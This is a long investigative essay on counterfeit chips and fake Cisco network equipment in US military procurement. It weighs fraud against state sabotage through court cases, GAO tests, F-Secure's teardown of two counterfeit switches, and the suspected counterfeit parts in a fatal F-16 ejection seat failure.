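Forty vendors offered to supply the nonexistent parts, and four filled the orders. To put an implant in a weapon, a saboteur has to prepare a doctored version of a part the weapon actually uses. Nobody could have prepared a stock of parts that never existed, so the four vendors must have sent whatever they had. This looks much more like dealers filling any order they could than like sabotage.

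This test is weaker evidence than it seems, however. GAO had made its invalid numbers by changing the portion of a real part number that specifies performance, and it acknowledged that the vendors might have ignored that portion. A careless clerk who shipped the nearest real chip would have produced the same result as a dishonest seller. When GAO tried a number that was not based on any real part, only one vendor made an offer, and GAO did not buy. GAO also did not send the four bogus parts to the laboratory, so nobody reported what was inside them. A saboteur with doctored regulators might also sell them under any number a customer requested.

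The condition of the other 12 parts is better evidence. Several batches that the vendors had advertised as coming from one production lot contained different versions of the silicon, or silicon of different sizes. As with the P-8A's chips, this suggests that somebody had gathered old parts from many places. Such a mixture would make it harder to add a hidden function, because each version would need its own modification. The simplest method would be to make many copies of one altered chip, which would produce a uniform batch.

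GAO warned that its sample "cannot be used to make inferences" about how common counterfeiting is. The committee had chosen the part numbers, the real chips were obsolete or rare, and GAO had bought from the cheapest sellers. All 16 purchases were bad, which shows how some sellers behaved when asked for something they could not honestly supply, but not what share of military chips are fake.

### Inside VisionTech

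Shannon Wren ran VisionTech from an office in Clearwater, Florida, and Stephanie McCloskey handled administration. According to *Counterfeit chips plague Pentagon weapons systems*, an investigation by the nonprofit Center for Public Integrity that drew on the court file, Wren was a drag racer who had nine employees and 867 American firms on his customer list. The company's website had a photo of a jet fighter.

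In September 2010 a federal court in Washington unsealed an indictment charging the owner and an employee of VisionTech with conspiracy, trafficking in counterfeit goods and mail fraud. The Justice Department's *Owner and Employee of Florida-based Company Indicted* (2010) put the company's receipts from counterfeit chips at about $15.9 million for 2007 through 2009. Prosecutors also alleged that the defendants imported about 59,540 chips with counterfeit marks, worth about $425,000, between December 2006 and August 2010.

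This figure is almost certainly the source of the 2011 reports in Wired and Business Insider that the Navy had bought 59,000 fake chips. The Navy was one of VisionTech's customers, but the figure is a count of imports, and many of those chips may never have reached any customer. The Justice Department's *Administrator of VisionTech Components, LLC Sentenced To 38 Months in Prison* (2011) says the 59,540 chips arrived on 35 occasions, up from 31 in the indictment. The Center found in the court records that customs officers had seized VisionTech's parts at the border on 35 occasions because they were so obviously fake. If these are the same shipments, as the matching number suggests, customs had stopped most of the chips in the headlines. VisionTech's actual sales were larger, since prosecutors spoke of hundreds of thousands of counterfeits.

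The press releases may also explain where the "back door" came from. In each of its three announcements about the case, the Justice Department included a general warning that counterfeits can contain malicious code or hidden back doors, but it did not claim in any of them that a VisionTech chip contained one. A hurried reader could easily have taken the warning as a description of the chips in the case.

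McCloskey pleaded guilty in November 2010, and the facts she admitted, published in the Justice Department's *Administrator of Florida-based VisionTech Components, LLC Pleads Guilty* (2010), are the best account of how the business worked. Wren told his staff to say that the chips came from manufacturers in Europe, although about 95 percent of the suppliers were in China and Hong Kong. Chips often arrived dirty, and Wren had employees polish the pins with large erasers. The company's certificates carried the signature of a "Quality Representative", but the company employed no engineer or quality expert. When customers complained that the chips were fake or didn't work, Wren preferred to send them other chips, and he refunded those who refused. Refunds over the three years came to more than $1 million, or at least 6 percent of the company's revenue.

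Investigators also found photographs on VisionTech's computers. One showed Wren's young son rubbing chips with Armor All, a product for shining car interiors. Others showed squalid workshops in China, which investigators thought probably made chips for the company.

### What Wren knew about where the chips would go

Several of the complaints came from buyers supplying military programs. In August 2007 VisionTech sold 75 fake chips meant for shipboard antennas in the Identification Friend or Foe system, which helps a crew tell whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. Naval Air Systems Command later warned that failures of VisionTech's chips could ground military aircraft or lead to mistaken attacks on friendly ones. In December 2009 the company sold 350 chips intended for a Navy ballistic missile defense radar.

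A batch of 1,500 chips marked with Intel's name, sold in April 2008, was intended for Raytheon. Raytheon told the court that the chips were flash memory, which it planned to use in the targeting system for the anti-radar missiles that F-16 fighters carry. It discovered the fraud when it tested some of the assembled circuits. Flash memory could be more useful to a saboteur than a transistor because it can hold code. But, as with the P-8A's programmable chips, the equipment's maker would ordinarily overwrite anything a previous owner had left there.

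In another sale, the order was for a company that made controllers for high-speed trains, and a representative of the buyer warned Wren that the chips were for a "life critical application." According to the indictment, VisionTech then sent 13 good chips for approval, followed by 1,987 fakes. This is the clearest evidence of what Wren knew, because he had been told that people could die if the chips failed. The customer had nothing to do with weapons, so the sale is explained by indifference and money, not by a plan against the American military.

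Wren's knowledge of the military orders is harder to establish. He advertised military parts and charged more for chips with military markings, so he knew he was selling to that market. But Raytheon, BAE Systems and Northrop Grumman bought his chips through other brokers. When the Justice Department announced the charges, it did not claim he knew which weapon each batch was for.

The department also said that the indictment did not suggest that any of the chips in the complaints had reached a weapon. Some people had evidently thought it did, because the Energy Department made the same point in a corrected safety advisory, *Revised Counterfeit Integrated Circuits Indictment* (2010). The advisory also described a batch that VisionTech had sold to SMT, the company that later tested GAO's purchases. SMT was buying for the maker of a handheld radiation detector, noticed that the chips were fake,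 and handed them to Homeland Security. Nobody knows where the rest of VisionTech's chips went. Prosecutor Sherri Schornstein said at McCloskey's plea hearing that her team had not had a chance to trace the thousands of transactions.

Wren pleaded not guilty and said that his Chinese supplier had cheated him. He died in May 2011 at 42, before his trial, so no jury decided what he had known or intended. His profit motive is fairly plain from his purchases, which included a $155,000 Ferrari, a $200,000 Rolls-Royce, a Bentley, more than 40 other vehicles, several houses and a boat. In October 2011 Judge Paul Friedman sentenced McCloskey to 38 months in prison. She claimed "willful blindness", meaning that she had deliberately ignored what would otherwise have been obvious, and agreed to forfeit the $166,141 she had earned in salary. An Immigration and Customs Enforcement official said that she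 and the company had put the country's security at risk for "self-serving, economic gains."

### Later prosecutions

In 2015 a federal court in Connecticut sentenced a Massachusetts dealer named Picone to 37 months in prison. He had imported thousands of fake chips from China and Hong Kong and sold them to customers that included contractors for the Navy's nuclear submarines, according to the Justice Department's *Massachusetts Man Sentenced to 37 Months in Prison*. Wren may not have known exactly where his chips were going, but Leslie Caldwell, who headed the department's criminal division, said Picone knew the parts were for nuclear submarines and took the risk "so that he could turn a profit" (quoted in The Day's *Massachusetts man sentenced for selling counterfeit components to military contractors*, 2015). Agents who searched his home and business found 12,960 counterfeit chips, which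 he admitted he intended to sell to Navy contractors.

Rogelio Vasquez, a dealer in Orange County, California, went further than either of them. The Justice Department's *O.C. Businessman Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* describes a trade that ran from 2009 to 2016. Vasquez knew his Chinese suppliers were sending him relabeled scrap, and he admitted telling them to do the marking. He also told a testing laboratory in China to write two versions of its report, one accurate and one without the tests that would have exposed the chips as used. He sold eight chips that he believed were for the B-1 bomber. Chips he sold in another deal passed through a subcontractor and a contractor into a classified Air Force weapon.

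This case was unusually serious because the seller believed he was supplying a bomber, arranged the fakery himself, and got his parts into a secret weapon. Yet the court record describes old chips with false labels, and Judge Josephine Staton, who sentenced him in 2019, said that he had endangered lives "for the sake of illicit profit". The investigators included staff from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites and would be expected to care a great deal about implants, but its official publicly called the case a "type of fraud".

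In the Justice Department's *Hao Yang Indictment* (2013), prosecutors alleged that Yang took over MS Technologies in March 2011, after the people running it returned to China, and then used the company to import and sell counterfeit chips, some of them military grade. Handing over a company this way would make sense for a Chinese intelligence operation, but also for a family business. Prosecutors said the conspiracy's aims included making money and hiding that the goods were counterfeit and came from China and Hong Kong.

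More recent prosecutions have also involved counterfeits other than chips. In July 2024 a court sentenced Steve Kim of California to three and a half years for selling more than $3.5 million worth of counterfeit, used or surplus fans to the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the military's spare parts, according to the Justice Department's *Man Sentenced for Selling $3.5M in Counterfeit and Substandard Electronics*. Kim made fake labels and fake tracing documents. Some of the fans were installed in, or meant for, a nuclear submarine, an aircraft's laser system and a surface-to-air missile system, according to the Justice Department's *California Resident Steve H.S. Kim Sentenced*. In June 2026 a grand jury in Tennessee indicted four contractors for allegedly supplying the same agency with unapproved fuel injectors, turbochargers and generators under false labels. All four pleaded not guilty,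 according to the Justice Department's *Four Contractors Indicted For Wire Fraud And Money Laundering* (2026). Onur Aksoy, who sold counterfeit Cisco network equipment, was sentenced to 78 months, Task & Purpose reported.

Fans and fuel injectors are much less useful to a saboteur than chips, yet the cases involve the same kinds of customer, the same forged paperwork and, in Kim's case, some of the same kinds of weapon. Fraudulent parts can clearly reach a submarine without any hidden purpose behind the fraud. Navy investigators treat all such fraud as a single crime, which they call product substitution. In a February 2026 article on DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, they grouped counterfeit chips with fake tourniquets and counterfeit bolts for fighter jets, and said that contractors substitute products "to cut costs and increase profits".

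Prosecutors did not charge sabotage or espionage in any of these cases. They charged fraud, trafficking in counterfeit goods and, in the Tennessee case, money laundering. This is modest evidence against sabotage or espionage, because prosecutors charge what they can prove. To convict Vasquez of fraud, they had to show that he lied about the chips, but they did not have to rule out tampering in China.

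### Could a state hide behind a seller who knows nothing?

This evidence concerns the sellers, and a government that wanted implants in American weapons would not need to tell them. Wren would have been an ideal carrier. He asked few questions, lied about the country of origin, employed nobody who could examine a chip, and cleaned off the dirt before shipping. According to the Center for Public Integrity, investigators learned that almost all of his parts came from a single factory in China. That factory could reach 867 American firms through one greedy dealer, which is the kind of access a foreign intelligence service would want.

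The objection is good, and it removes most of the force of the evidence about motive. Greedy sellers are to be expected if the trade is only fraud, but also if a state is secretly using it, since their greed makes them useful to the state. Wren's Ferrari therefore doesn't help decide between the two explanations, which only evidence about the chips or the people who made them can do.

The condition of the chips suggests fraud rather than sabotage. VisionTech's were often dirty, customers sent many back, and customs officers caught dozens of shipments. A state that had paid to build an implant would have needed it to get through customs, and could easily have paid someone to make the package look right. All 12 of the GAO purchases that SMT tested also failed a visual inspection, which a 2010 Commerce Department survey had found was the one check most brokers relied on.

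In this trade the customer decides which chip the workshop will imitate, and the workshop finds something that will pass. Vasquez in California told the workshops what to print. GAO told vendors which part numbers and dates it wanted, and they usually answered within a day. A state could still use this trade, but it would have to keep doctored versions of many old chips in stock or wait for a useful order and then substitute its own. Keeping that stock would be expensive. Substitution is more plausible for memory and programmable chips, whose contents someone could change quickly, than for chips that would need new silicon. Either way, whether the doctored chip ended up in the right weapon would depend on a chain of brokers.

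A more careful state could avoid most of these problems by mixing a small number of well-made doctored chips in with the junk, and the evidence from sellers cannot rule this out. Customers complained to VisionTech about chips that failed or looked wrong. A well-made doctored chip would have worked and looked normal, so it would most likely be among the thousands of sales that prosecutors never traced.

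## Counterfeit Cisco network equipment in military use

VisionTech and most of the other dealers sold single chips, which someone else then built into a radar or a missile. Some dealers sold the military complete routers, which pass data between networks, and switches, which connect the computers within a network. These machines carried the name of Cisco Systems, the American company that dominated the market.

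Counterfeit Cisco equipment is the strongest reason to think that counterfeits could be more than a reliability problem. The transistors in the SH-60B's sight ran no program and had no apparent way to receive a signal, but a network switch runs a large program, constantly exchanges data with other machines, and usually takes its settings from a remote administrator. If a counterfeiter hid extra instructions in that program, an outsider who could reach the network might use them to copy or block traffic or turn the switch off.

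### Operation Cisco Raider

In February 2008, American and Canadian authorities announced the results of a campaign against fake Cisco equipment made in China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Departments of Justice and Homeland Security Announce International Initiative Against Traffickers* (2008), they had made more than 400 seizures of hardware and labels, with an estimated retail value of more than $76 million.

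The FBI's part of this effort was Operation Cisco Raider, 15 investigations run from nine field offices. Over two years, the investigations uncovered about 3,500 counterfeit components with a retail value of about $3.5 million and led to ten convictions. The Justice Department counted 36 search warrants, while the FBI (2008) counted 39 in a statement ten weeks later. Press discrepancies were larger. Nextgov's *FBI partially blames procurement rules for fake IT products* (2008) credited Cisco Raider with the wider effort's entire $76 million and misreported the 400 seizures as 400 pieces of hardware, although customs and immigration agents alone had seized more than 74,000 components and labels.

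*Dangerous Fakes* reported that hundreds of counterfeit routers were sold to the four services over four years. One company, eGlobe Solutions, sold fakes to the Naval Academy, two naval warfare centers and an air base in Germany. ABC News' *Counterfeit Chinese Technology* (2008) identified the base as Spangdahlem, home of the 52nd Fighter Wing, and listed the missile maker Raytheon among the buyers.

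In another case, prosecutors alleged that the brothers Michael and Robert Edman bought counterfeits from a man in China and shipped some of them directly to the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the FBI. The customers had ordered from a retailer that left delivery to its supplier. Unlike whoever sold the SH-60B's transistors, a dealer who ships directly to the Marine Corps knows where the goods are going and could choose which customer receives a tampered device. Prosecutors charged the Edmans only with trafficking in counterfeit goods.

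Fakes could also be hard to recognize. Lockheed Martin chose American Data and Computer Products to supply switches for a Navy project. Robert Castro, the supplier's president, told Nextgov that 48 of the 68 switches he had bought from a Florida reseller were Chinese counterfeits. Cisco inspected them at Lockheed's undersea systems plant in Virginia and declared them original. Castro said he then proved them fake by matching their serial numbers with those of a real Cisco product. This account comes from Castro, who had his own reputation to protect, and Lockheed did not answer Nextgov's questions.

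### What the FBI and Cisco said about hidden access

On January 11, 2008, the FBI's Cyber Division briefed officials at the White House Office of Management and Budget. Someone later leaked the briefing slides to Above Top Secret, a conspiracy website. The slides are the main source of the idea that the fake routers were a Chinese spying operation.

The FBI had written that the equipment could let an enemy cause systems to fail or get into secure ones, and that it might weaken encryption. It did not know whether the trade was for profit or state-sponsored, which it called an "intelligence gap." Markoff (2008) reported in the New York Times article *F.B.I. Says the Military Had Bogus Computer Gear* that the bureau was still not certain of the motive. The bureau also said that it was not accusing the Chinese government of spying, according to Dark Reading's *FBI Fears Counterfeit Networking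 Equipment Could Compromise Security* (2008). The FBI's public statement after the leak described "illegal distributors" and did not mention hidden access.

The slides also listed past failures of the kind one would expect from cheap hardware. Fake equipment had shut down networks, and one device had caught fire, according to CRN's *Cisco Channel At Center of FBI Raid On Counterfeit Gear*.

Cisco spokesman John Noh said the company tested the counterfeits it found and had never discovered a back door in any of them, ABC News reported in *FBI Worried as DoD Sold Counterfeit Networking Gear*. Cisco believed the counterfeiters wanted money. The price difference supports this, since the FBI's slides put a counterfeit router at about a sixth of the price of a genuine one, according to Freedom to Tinker (2008), a technology policy blog at Princeton. The blog concluded that the fakes were "faithful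 knock-offs of legitimate products."

Cisco knew its own designs better than anyone, so its denial carries a lot of weight. It had commercial reasons both to calm customers whose networks might contain the fakes and to frighten them away from unauthorized sellers, so it is unclear whether its commercial interest favored a denial. A bigger weakness is that Noh did not support his statement with test results that an outsider could check. If Castro was right about the Lockheed switches, Cisco's inspectors had also accepted dozens of fakes as genuine, and a well-hidden software change would have been harder to spot than a false serial number.

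Alan Paller, director of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity organization, told Nextgov that none of the equipment found in the FBI's investigation appeared to have back doors. He said the government should still be seriously concerned because an enemy could have built them in.

The usual advice was and still is to buy from authorized sellers, which would have prevented all seven incidents that General O'Reilly described at the Missile Defense Agency. That advice offered less protection against counterfeit Cisco equipment. The FBI found that some of Cisco's Gold and Silver partners had bought fakes and sold them to the government and defense contractors. It blamed purchasing rules that favored the lowest bid and let contractors pass orders down a chain of subcontractors.

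The campaign continued as Operation Network Raider. By May 2010, the authorities had secured 30 felony convictions and made more than 700 seizures, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Departments of Justice and Homeland Security Announce 30 Convictions*. Those convicted included Ehab Ashoor, a Texas reseller who had won a contract to supply 200 Cisco parts. Federal agents intercepted his counterfeits before anyone installed them in Iraq, CRN's *Cisco Counterfeiting On the Rise?* reported. He received a 51-month prison sentence, according to Prince (2010) in *Traffickers in Counterfeit Cisco Networking Hardware Taken Down by Feds*.

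### What F-Secure found inside two fake switches

The first detailed public examination of counterfeit Cisco equipment was *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020), which describes how the hardware team at F-Secure, a Finnish security firm, took apart two counterfeit Catalyst 2960-X switches from a private company.

An IT company unknowingly bought counterfeit Cisco switches, and some of them stopped working after it upgraded their software in the fall of 2019. The failed switches still started up but no longer passed data, and they displayed a warning that Cisco might not have made them. Going back to the old software did not help. The company learned that the switches were counterfeit while negotiating replacements with the vendor, and its chief of information security wanted to know whether someone had used them to get into the network.

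F-Secure set out to answer two questions: whether the fakes contained any back door, and how they had got past Cisco's check that the hardware was genuine. It compared three machines:

- a genuine switch from an authorized distributor, which the manufacturer confirmed as authentic;
- Counterfeit A, which still worked and ran the software it had come with;
- Counterfeit B, which the upgrade had disabled.

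The team first compared the cases. The port numbers on a fake were bright white instead of gray, and the lettering was slightly out of line. Neither fake had the holographic sticker that Cisco puts on its circuit boards. The team then recorded the machines' startup messages, removed their memory chips, and read the contents. It compared these with official copies of the matching Cisco software and worked out what any altered code did.

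The main Cisco software on Counterfeit A was an exact copy of the official version, but the counterfeiters had changed the hardware and the software that starts the machine. Counterfeit A had a small extra circuit board, covered with a blob of resin. For Counterfeit B, somebody had redesigned the main board to do the same job and had erased the markings from two of its chips. In both machines, the changes bypassed Cisco's authenticity check each time the switch started, so that it would run. The upgrade almost certainly overwrote some of these changes, which explains why the switches failed.

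Janushkevich concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that nobody had added a back door. The only purpose the team found for the altered code was getting around Cisco's protections. This is much better evidence than Cisco's 2008 assurance, because the team published its method and looked where a back door would most likely be. F-Secure also makes money from companies that worry about back doors, so finding one would have been more profitable.

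The conclusion is stronger for Counterfeit A than for Counterfeit B. One chip on Counterfeit B held data that seemed to be encrypted, which the team could not analyze, and the team could not determine exactly what the other chip with erased markings did. The upgrade had also installed newer start-up software on Counterfeit B before F-Secure received it, and probably destroyed some of what the counterfeiters had put there. The finding for Counterfeit B is therefore closer to "we found nothing in the parts we could read." Two switches from one buyer are also weak evidence about the many thousands that other buyers installed.

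### Fraud that uses a saboteur's methods

In the chip cases, an implant would have added cost without raising the selling price, which was a good argument against sabotage. In Counterfeit B, however, the extra circuitry made the product salable, and somebody spent a lot of money on it. Janushkevich judged that the forgers either had access to Cisco's confidential design files or had invested heavily in reconstructing them from genuine boards.

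The counterfeiters also tried to hide their code by scrambling it in several layers, each of which the team had to undo before it could read the next. If this had turned up in a Navy switch in 2008, it would have looked like proof of espionage. F-Secure did not establish a reason for it, but the counterfeiters may have wanted to keep Cisco from finding the trick, or rival counterfeiters from copying it.

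The counterfeit switches contained custom hardware and hidden code that changed how they behaved without the owner's knowledge. This fits most of the definition of a malicious implant, but the additions were not meant to harm the owner, who got a switch that worked until the upgrade. They did the same thing at every start, with no trigger that F-Secure could find and no instructions from outside, so they did not give anyone a control channel.

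Turning a counterfeit switch into one with a control channel would take much less work than starting from a genuine switch, because the counterfeiters have already done the hardest part. According to TechCentral.ie's *F-Secure details enterprise security threats posed by counterfeit network gear* (2020), F-Secure said that someone could easily modify units like these to add back doors. In Help Net Security's *Investigation highlights the dangers of using counterfeit Cisco switches* (2020), Janushkevich said that the counterfeiters probably just wanted money, but that attackers use the same kind of approach to get secret access to companies.

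The altered switch is also less secure, even if its maker never tries to access it. Cisco's check is partly meant to stop a machine from running software that somebody has tampered with. The counterfeiters had to bypass that check to sell their product, so it no longer protects against anyone else's tampering either. Janushkevich gave the example of an attacker who has already broken into the switch over the network and would find it easier to keep that access on a fake. An old memory chip with a false date doesn't help an intruder in a comparable way.

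Counterfeit A's makers exploited a weakness in a security unit inside the switch's main chip, which another company, Applied Micro, had made. The genuine switch had the same weakness, and F-Secure believed that nobody had published it before. The people who found and exploited it were apparently in the business of selling cheap switches, which somewhat weakens the idea that only a government would have the skill.

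### The prosecution of Onur Aksoy

Unlike the switches F-Secure examined, the fake Cisco equipment sold by Onur Aksoy had a known connection to the military. Counterfeiters had altered both for the same commercial reason.

Aksoy, a Florida resident, ran at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least 10 on eBay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024) reports that these businesses imported tens of thousands of altered devices from China and Hong Kong and brought in more than $100 million. When prosecutors charged him, they estimated that the goods would have been worth over $1 billion at retail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Charged in Scheme to Traffic*. At his sentencing the figure was "hundreds of millions of dollars", which is the safer estimate.

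Most of the devices were real Cisco products of older, cheaper models, and some had been thrown away. Workers in China made them look like new and more expensive models. This much resembles the Shantou chip trade, but the workers often also added pirated Cisco software and components that got around Cisco's license and authenticity checks.

Many of the fakes failed or never worked, and some seriously damaged their users' networks. They turned up in hospitals and schools, in classified information systems, and in Navy, Air Force and Army operations. The Justice Department named platforms supporting these aircraft:

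- the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters;
- the AH-64 Apache attack helicopter;
- the P-8 patrol aircraft;
- the B-52 bomber.

The phrase "platforms supporting" an aircraft is vague, and the department did not claim that fake switches were flying in F-22s. The one concrete example came from Bryan Denny of the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, the Pentagon inspector general's investigators, who mentioned flight simulators for the F-15 and the P-8. A broken simulator wastes money and training time, but it doesn't bring down an airplane. The classified systems are more serious, since a working back door there could be worth more to a foreign government than almost anything else in the counterfeit record.

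Aksoy kept dealing in counterfeit Cisco equipment for years after customs officers and Cisco had noticed him. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments meant for his companies between 2014 and 2022, and he answered some of the seizures with false paperwork under the name "Dave Durden". Cisco sent him seven letters telling him to stop, and he had his lawyer answer at least two of them with forged documents. In July 2021 agents searched his warehouse and seized about 1,156 fake devices. He pleaded guilty in June 2023, and on May 1, 2024, a federal court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. He also agreed to pay Cisco $100 million.

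The seizures gave investigators many machines to examine, and someone looked closely enough to find the components that bypassed Cisco's checks. Those components are close to where a back door would be. The Justice Department described problems with the devices' performance, function and safety, but did not mention hidden access. Denny called the scheme "greed-driven". The announcement also omitted the general warning about back doors that had appeared in all three VisionTech announcements.

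This is fairly good evidence that the fakes were not a spying operation, but it is seriously limited because the department did not say how many devices anyone had taken apart, or whether those from the classified systems were among them. Andrea Barisani, F-Secure's head of hardware security, told Help Net Security that an organization can't know whether a modified device had a larger effect on its security "without tearing down the hardware and examining it from the ground up." Doing that for two switches took a team of specialists, so it is hard to believe that anyone has done it for tens of thousands.

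### Why a fake switch is different from a fake chip

Three of the reasons for thinking that counterfeit chips gave nobody control of a weapon are much weaker for a counterfeit switch.

Counterfeit switches differ from counterfeit chips in three ways that make outside control more plausible. Sanding and reprinting a chip doesn't change its circuit, but the makers of fake switches changed both the hardware and the software. Equipment manufacturers usually overwrite whatever a previous owner left on a chip, whereas the buyer of a switch mostly runs the software it came with. When an IT company did replace the software on its switches, it exposed the fraud, which suggests that routine upgrades can help detect fakes as well as break them. A transistor or memory chip also has no obvious way to receive a command, while a switch is built to receive data.

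A switch on a closed military network may be connected to hundreds of computers and to nothing outside the base. Someone in Shenzhen could not use a hidden function in it without another way into that network, unless he had set the function in advance to act on a certain date or when certain traffic passed through. The function would also have to survive software upgrades. The additions in the counterfeit switches F-Secure examined did not, which makes it less likely that they were meant for spying.

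The remaining grounds, the counterfeiters' motive and the examination results, both point to fraud. They are weaker than the physical grounds that apply to a transistor, because motives can change and someone else could exploit what the counterfeiters built.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent figures on fake Cisco parts come from Russia, where companies have had to look elsewhere for spare parts since Western manufacturers stopped selling there in 2022. K2Tech, a Russian IT services firm, tested 2,500 components, including memory modules, drives and batteries, in its own laboratories in 2024 and 2025. According to ServerNews' *Доля контрафактных комплектующих для зарубежного инфраструктурного оборудования в России приблизилась к 20 %*, 19 percent of the Cisco parts were fake, close to the 18.2 percent average for all brands tested. CNews' *Cisco Systems* page lists the result under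 May 14, 2026.

K2Tech sells maintenance, and the market it describes is cut off from its normal suppliers, which makes it a poor guide to what the Pentagon buys. But in one of the three types of fake it described, counterfeiters had rewritten the device's built-in software as well as copying its appearance, to imitate drives for storage systems. The drives either didn't work or soon failed. Altering software for profit is evidently an ordinary technique in this trade.

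Governments have meanwhile become more worried about genuine equipment. In 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission barred new models of foreign-made consumer routers, citing the danger of a "built-in backdoor", as ITPro's *US bans foreign-made routers over security risks* reported. The same year, the British and American cybersecurity agencies warned that an unidentified group had been using software flaws to take control of genuine Cisco network products since 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN users targeted in series of cyber attacks*.

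Installing the manufacturer's update fixes such flaws, but it may make a switch like the ones F-Secure examined stop working. Without the update, the switch keeps every flaw that Cisco has since repaired.

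## The F-16 ejection seat failure of June 2020

First Lieutenant David Schmitz, a 32-year-old Air Force pilot, died on June 30, 2020, at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina, after his seat ejected him from his F-16 but did not open his parachute. The Air Force Research Laboratory later found up to ten suspected counterfeit parts on the seat's circuit board. A counterfeit part may have caused his death, but no one has proven this.

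### The landing and the ejection

Schmitz's night training flight was to include his first attempt at aerial refueling, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash at Shaw AFB*. He could not hold his position behind the tanker and had to return early. The fullest account of what happened next is the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2020), which Major General Randal Efferson signed as board president.

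A bar of white lights stands about 1,000 feet before the runway. Schmitz mistook it for the start of the runway, came down too early and hit an antenna array, which broke his left landing gear. He climbed away with about thirty minutes of fuel left. He discussed the damage by radio for more than twenty minutes with an experienced pilot flying alongside him and with the supervisor in the control tower. They decided that he should land and use the hook under the tail to catch a steel cable stretched across the runway.

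The supervisor could have phoned the emergency hotline run by Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, but he thought the checklist covered the situation. Lockheed's engineers knew of two earlier F-16s with similar damage, whose pilots had both ejected.

The hook hit the cable without catching it, and the left wing dropped onto the runway. Schmitz pulled the ejection handle at 129 knots. His seat, an ACES II, was supposed to save a pilot with failed landing gear at any speed up to 200 knots.

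The seat's gas pressure and rockets worked, removing the canopy and pushing Schmitz out. An electronic box on the seat, the Digital Recovery Sequencer, should then have fired six small explosive devices to steady the seat, release him from it and open the parachute, so that he had a parachute in less than two seconds. None fired, and he stayed strapped in the seat until it hit the ground, 6.27 seconds after it left the aircraft.

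The seat had a backup handle beside Schmitz's right thigh for opening the parachute by hand. The laboratory calculated that he had 3.475 seconds to pull it. Efferson thought he had only one or two, because a pilot experiences 9 to 14 times the force of gravity during ejection and needs a moment to recover. Schmitz was also in the dark, in a seat that was probably tumbling.

In 2014 another F-16 pilot's sequencer had failed in a somewhat similar way. Although he had more than 2,600 flying hours and ejected in daylight at 7,500 feet, he needed about four seconds to realize something was wrong and pull the handle. He survived with minor injuries. If Schmitz had ejected at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, as the base's procedure for a planned ejection directed, he would have had roughly 14 to 18 seconds.

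### Why the sequencer failed, according to the Air Force

Efferson concluded that Schmitz caused the accident by misreading the approach lights. He also found that the supervisor's decision not to call Lockheed and the failure of the seat contributed substantially.

The sequencer has three channels and acts only when at least two agree. The laboratory found that channel 2 had failed with a critical error when the power came on, and that electrical noise had disabled channel 3. With only channel 1 left, the sequencer could not act.

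The Air Force already knew about the noise, which had appeared in about 9 percent of all live ejections and ground tests. In January 2016 it ordered maintainers to prevent the noise by installing a small plug at each seat's next three-yearly inspection. When Schmitz's aircraft came due in August 2017, no plugs were available, so the Air Force postponed the installation until August 2020.

The sequencer passed the end of its ten-year service life in February 2019. The Air Force extended that life three times, twice because it lacked parts and the third time so that maintainers could combine the replacement with other work. The aircraft was due for that work on July 8, 2020, eight days after Schmitz died.

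Overdue maintenance is the best-supported explanation. Engineers told the board that with the plug in place, channels 1 and 3 would have agreed and the seat would have worked. Military.com's *Air Force Knew It Had Ejection Seat Problem* (2021) reported that the Air Force had seen no need to speed up work on the sequencers because it was already underway, and that even after the accident it did not order a comprehensive effort to speed it up.

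But the missing plug explains only channel 3. One noisy channel should be harmless as long as the other two agree, which is presumably why the Air Force could tolerate the problem for years. Schmitz died because channel 2 also failed that night, and Efferson gave no reason for that. Repairing either channel would have saved him. The Air Force understood the channel 3 failure and had a remedy on order, so it's natural that the report concentrated on that failure. Any case against a counterfeit part has to be about channel 2.

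### What the laboratory saw

Efferson's report doesn't mention counterfeits. The laboratory's findings were in attachments, which the Air Force left out of the copy it gave to the pilot's widow, Valerie Schmitz. She learned about the suspect parts from the attachments, which she obtained through a records request in September 2021, according to a letter from her lawyer, James Brauchle (2022). Defense News' *An F-16 pilot died when his ejection seat failed. Was it counterfeit?* (2022) described the Air Force as having "buried" the information.

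Valerie Schmitz's *Amended Complaint* (2022) lists ten suspect parts: six power transistors and four flash memory chips (three serial and one parallel), which keep their contents without power. The laboratory also suspected an accelerometer, a chip that measures acceleration, which would bring the total to eleven.

The transistors were an obsolete type, heavily gouged, and lacked the protective film that normally covers a finished circuit board. The serial memory chips showed "blacktopping" and "ghost markings" (traces of earlier printing), according to Brauchle (2023) in *Joint Request for Tangible and Documentary Evidence*, a letter he wrote on behalf of both sides in the lawsuit.

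These are good reasons for suspicion, but they are based on the outside of the parts. According to Air Force Times' *An F-16 pilot died when his ejection seat failed. Was it counterfeit?* (2022), the laboratory wrote that the parts were "strictly considered suspect at this time". To be more confident, it would have had to open the parts, which destroys them, and examine the boards of other sequencers. Brauchle wrote in 2022 that the Air Force had given the widow no sign that anyone had done this.

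Here, as elsewhere, "suspect" meant only that the parts looked wrong, not that they made the seat fail. According to Brauchle's joint letter, which asked for the supporting documents, the laboratory said there was no evidence that any suspect part had caused the failure, and that counterfeit parts would not necessarily stop the seat from working. Valerie Schmitz's complaint, however, says the laboratory "determined that counterfeit parts may have contributed". Both statements can be true, because a laboratory cannot tell whether a part contributed to a failure without testing it.

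### Why a fake is so hard to blame

The strongest suspect is the parallel flash chip in channel 2. Chips of this type hold the program that runs the sequencer, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Teledyne, which made the sequencer. A worn-out chip that could not deliver its program properly would be expected to cause a critical error at power-on. The counterfeit theory is plausible because the chip was under suspicion and was in the channel whose behavior nobody has explained, but this is an inference from the chip's position, and no published test supports it.

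Proving that a counterfeit chip caused the failure would require showing that the chip was in the seat that night, that it was fake, that it produced the error, and that it failed because of what a counterfeiter did to it. Genuine chips also fail, especially in a box past its service life, and many relabeled chips work.

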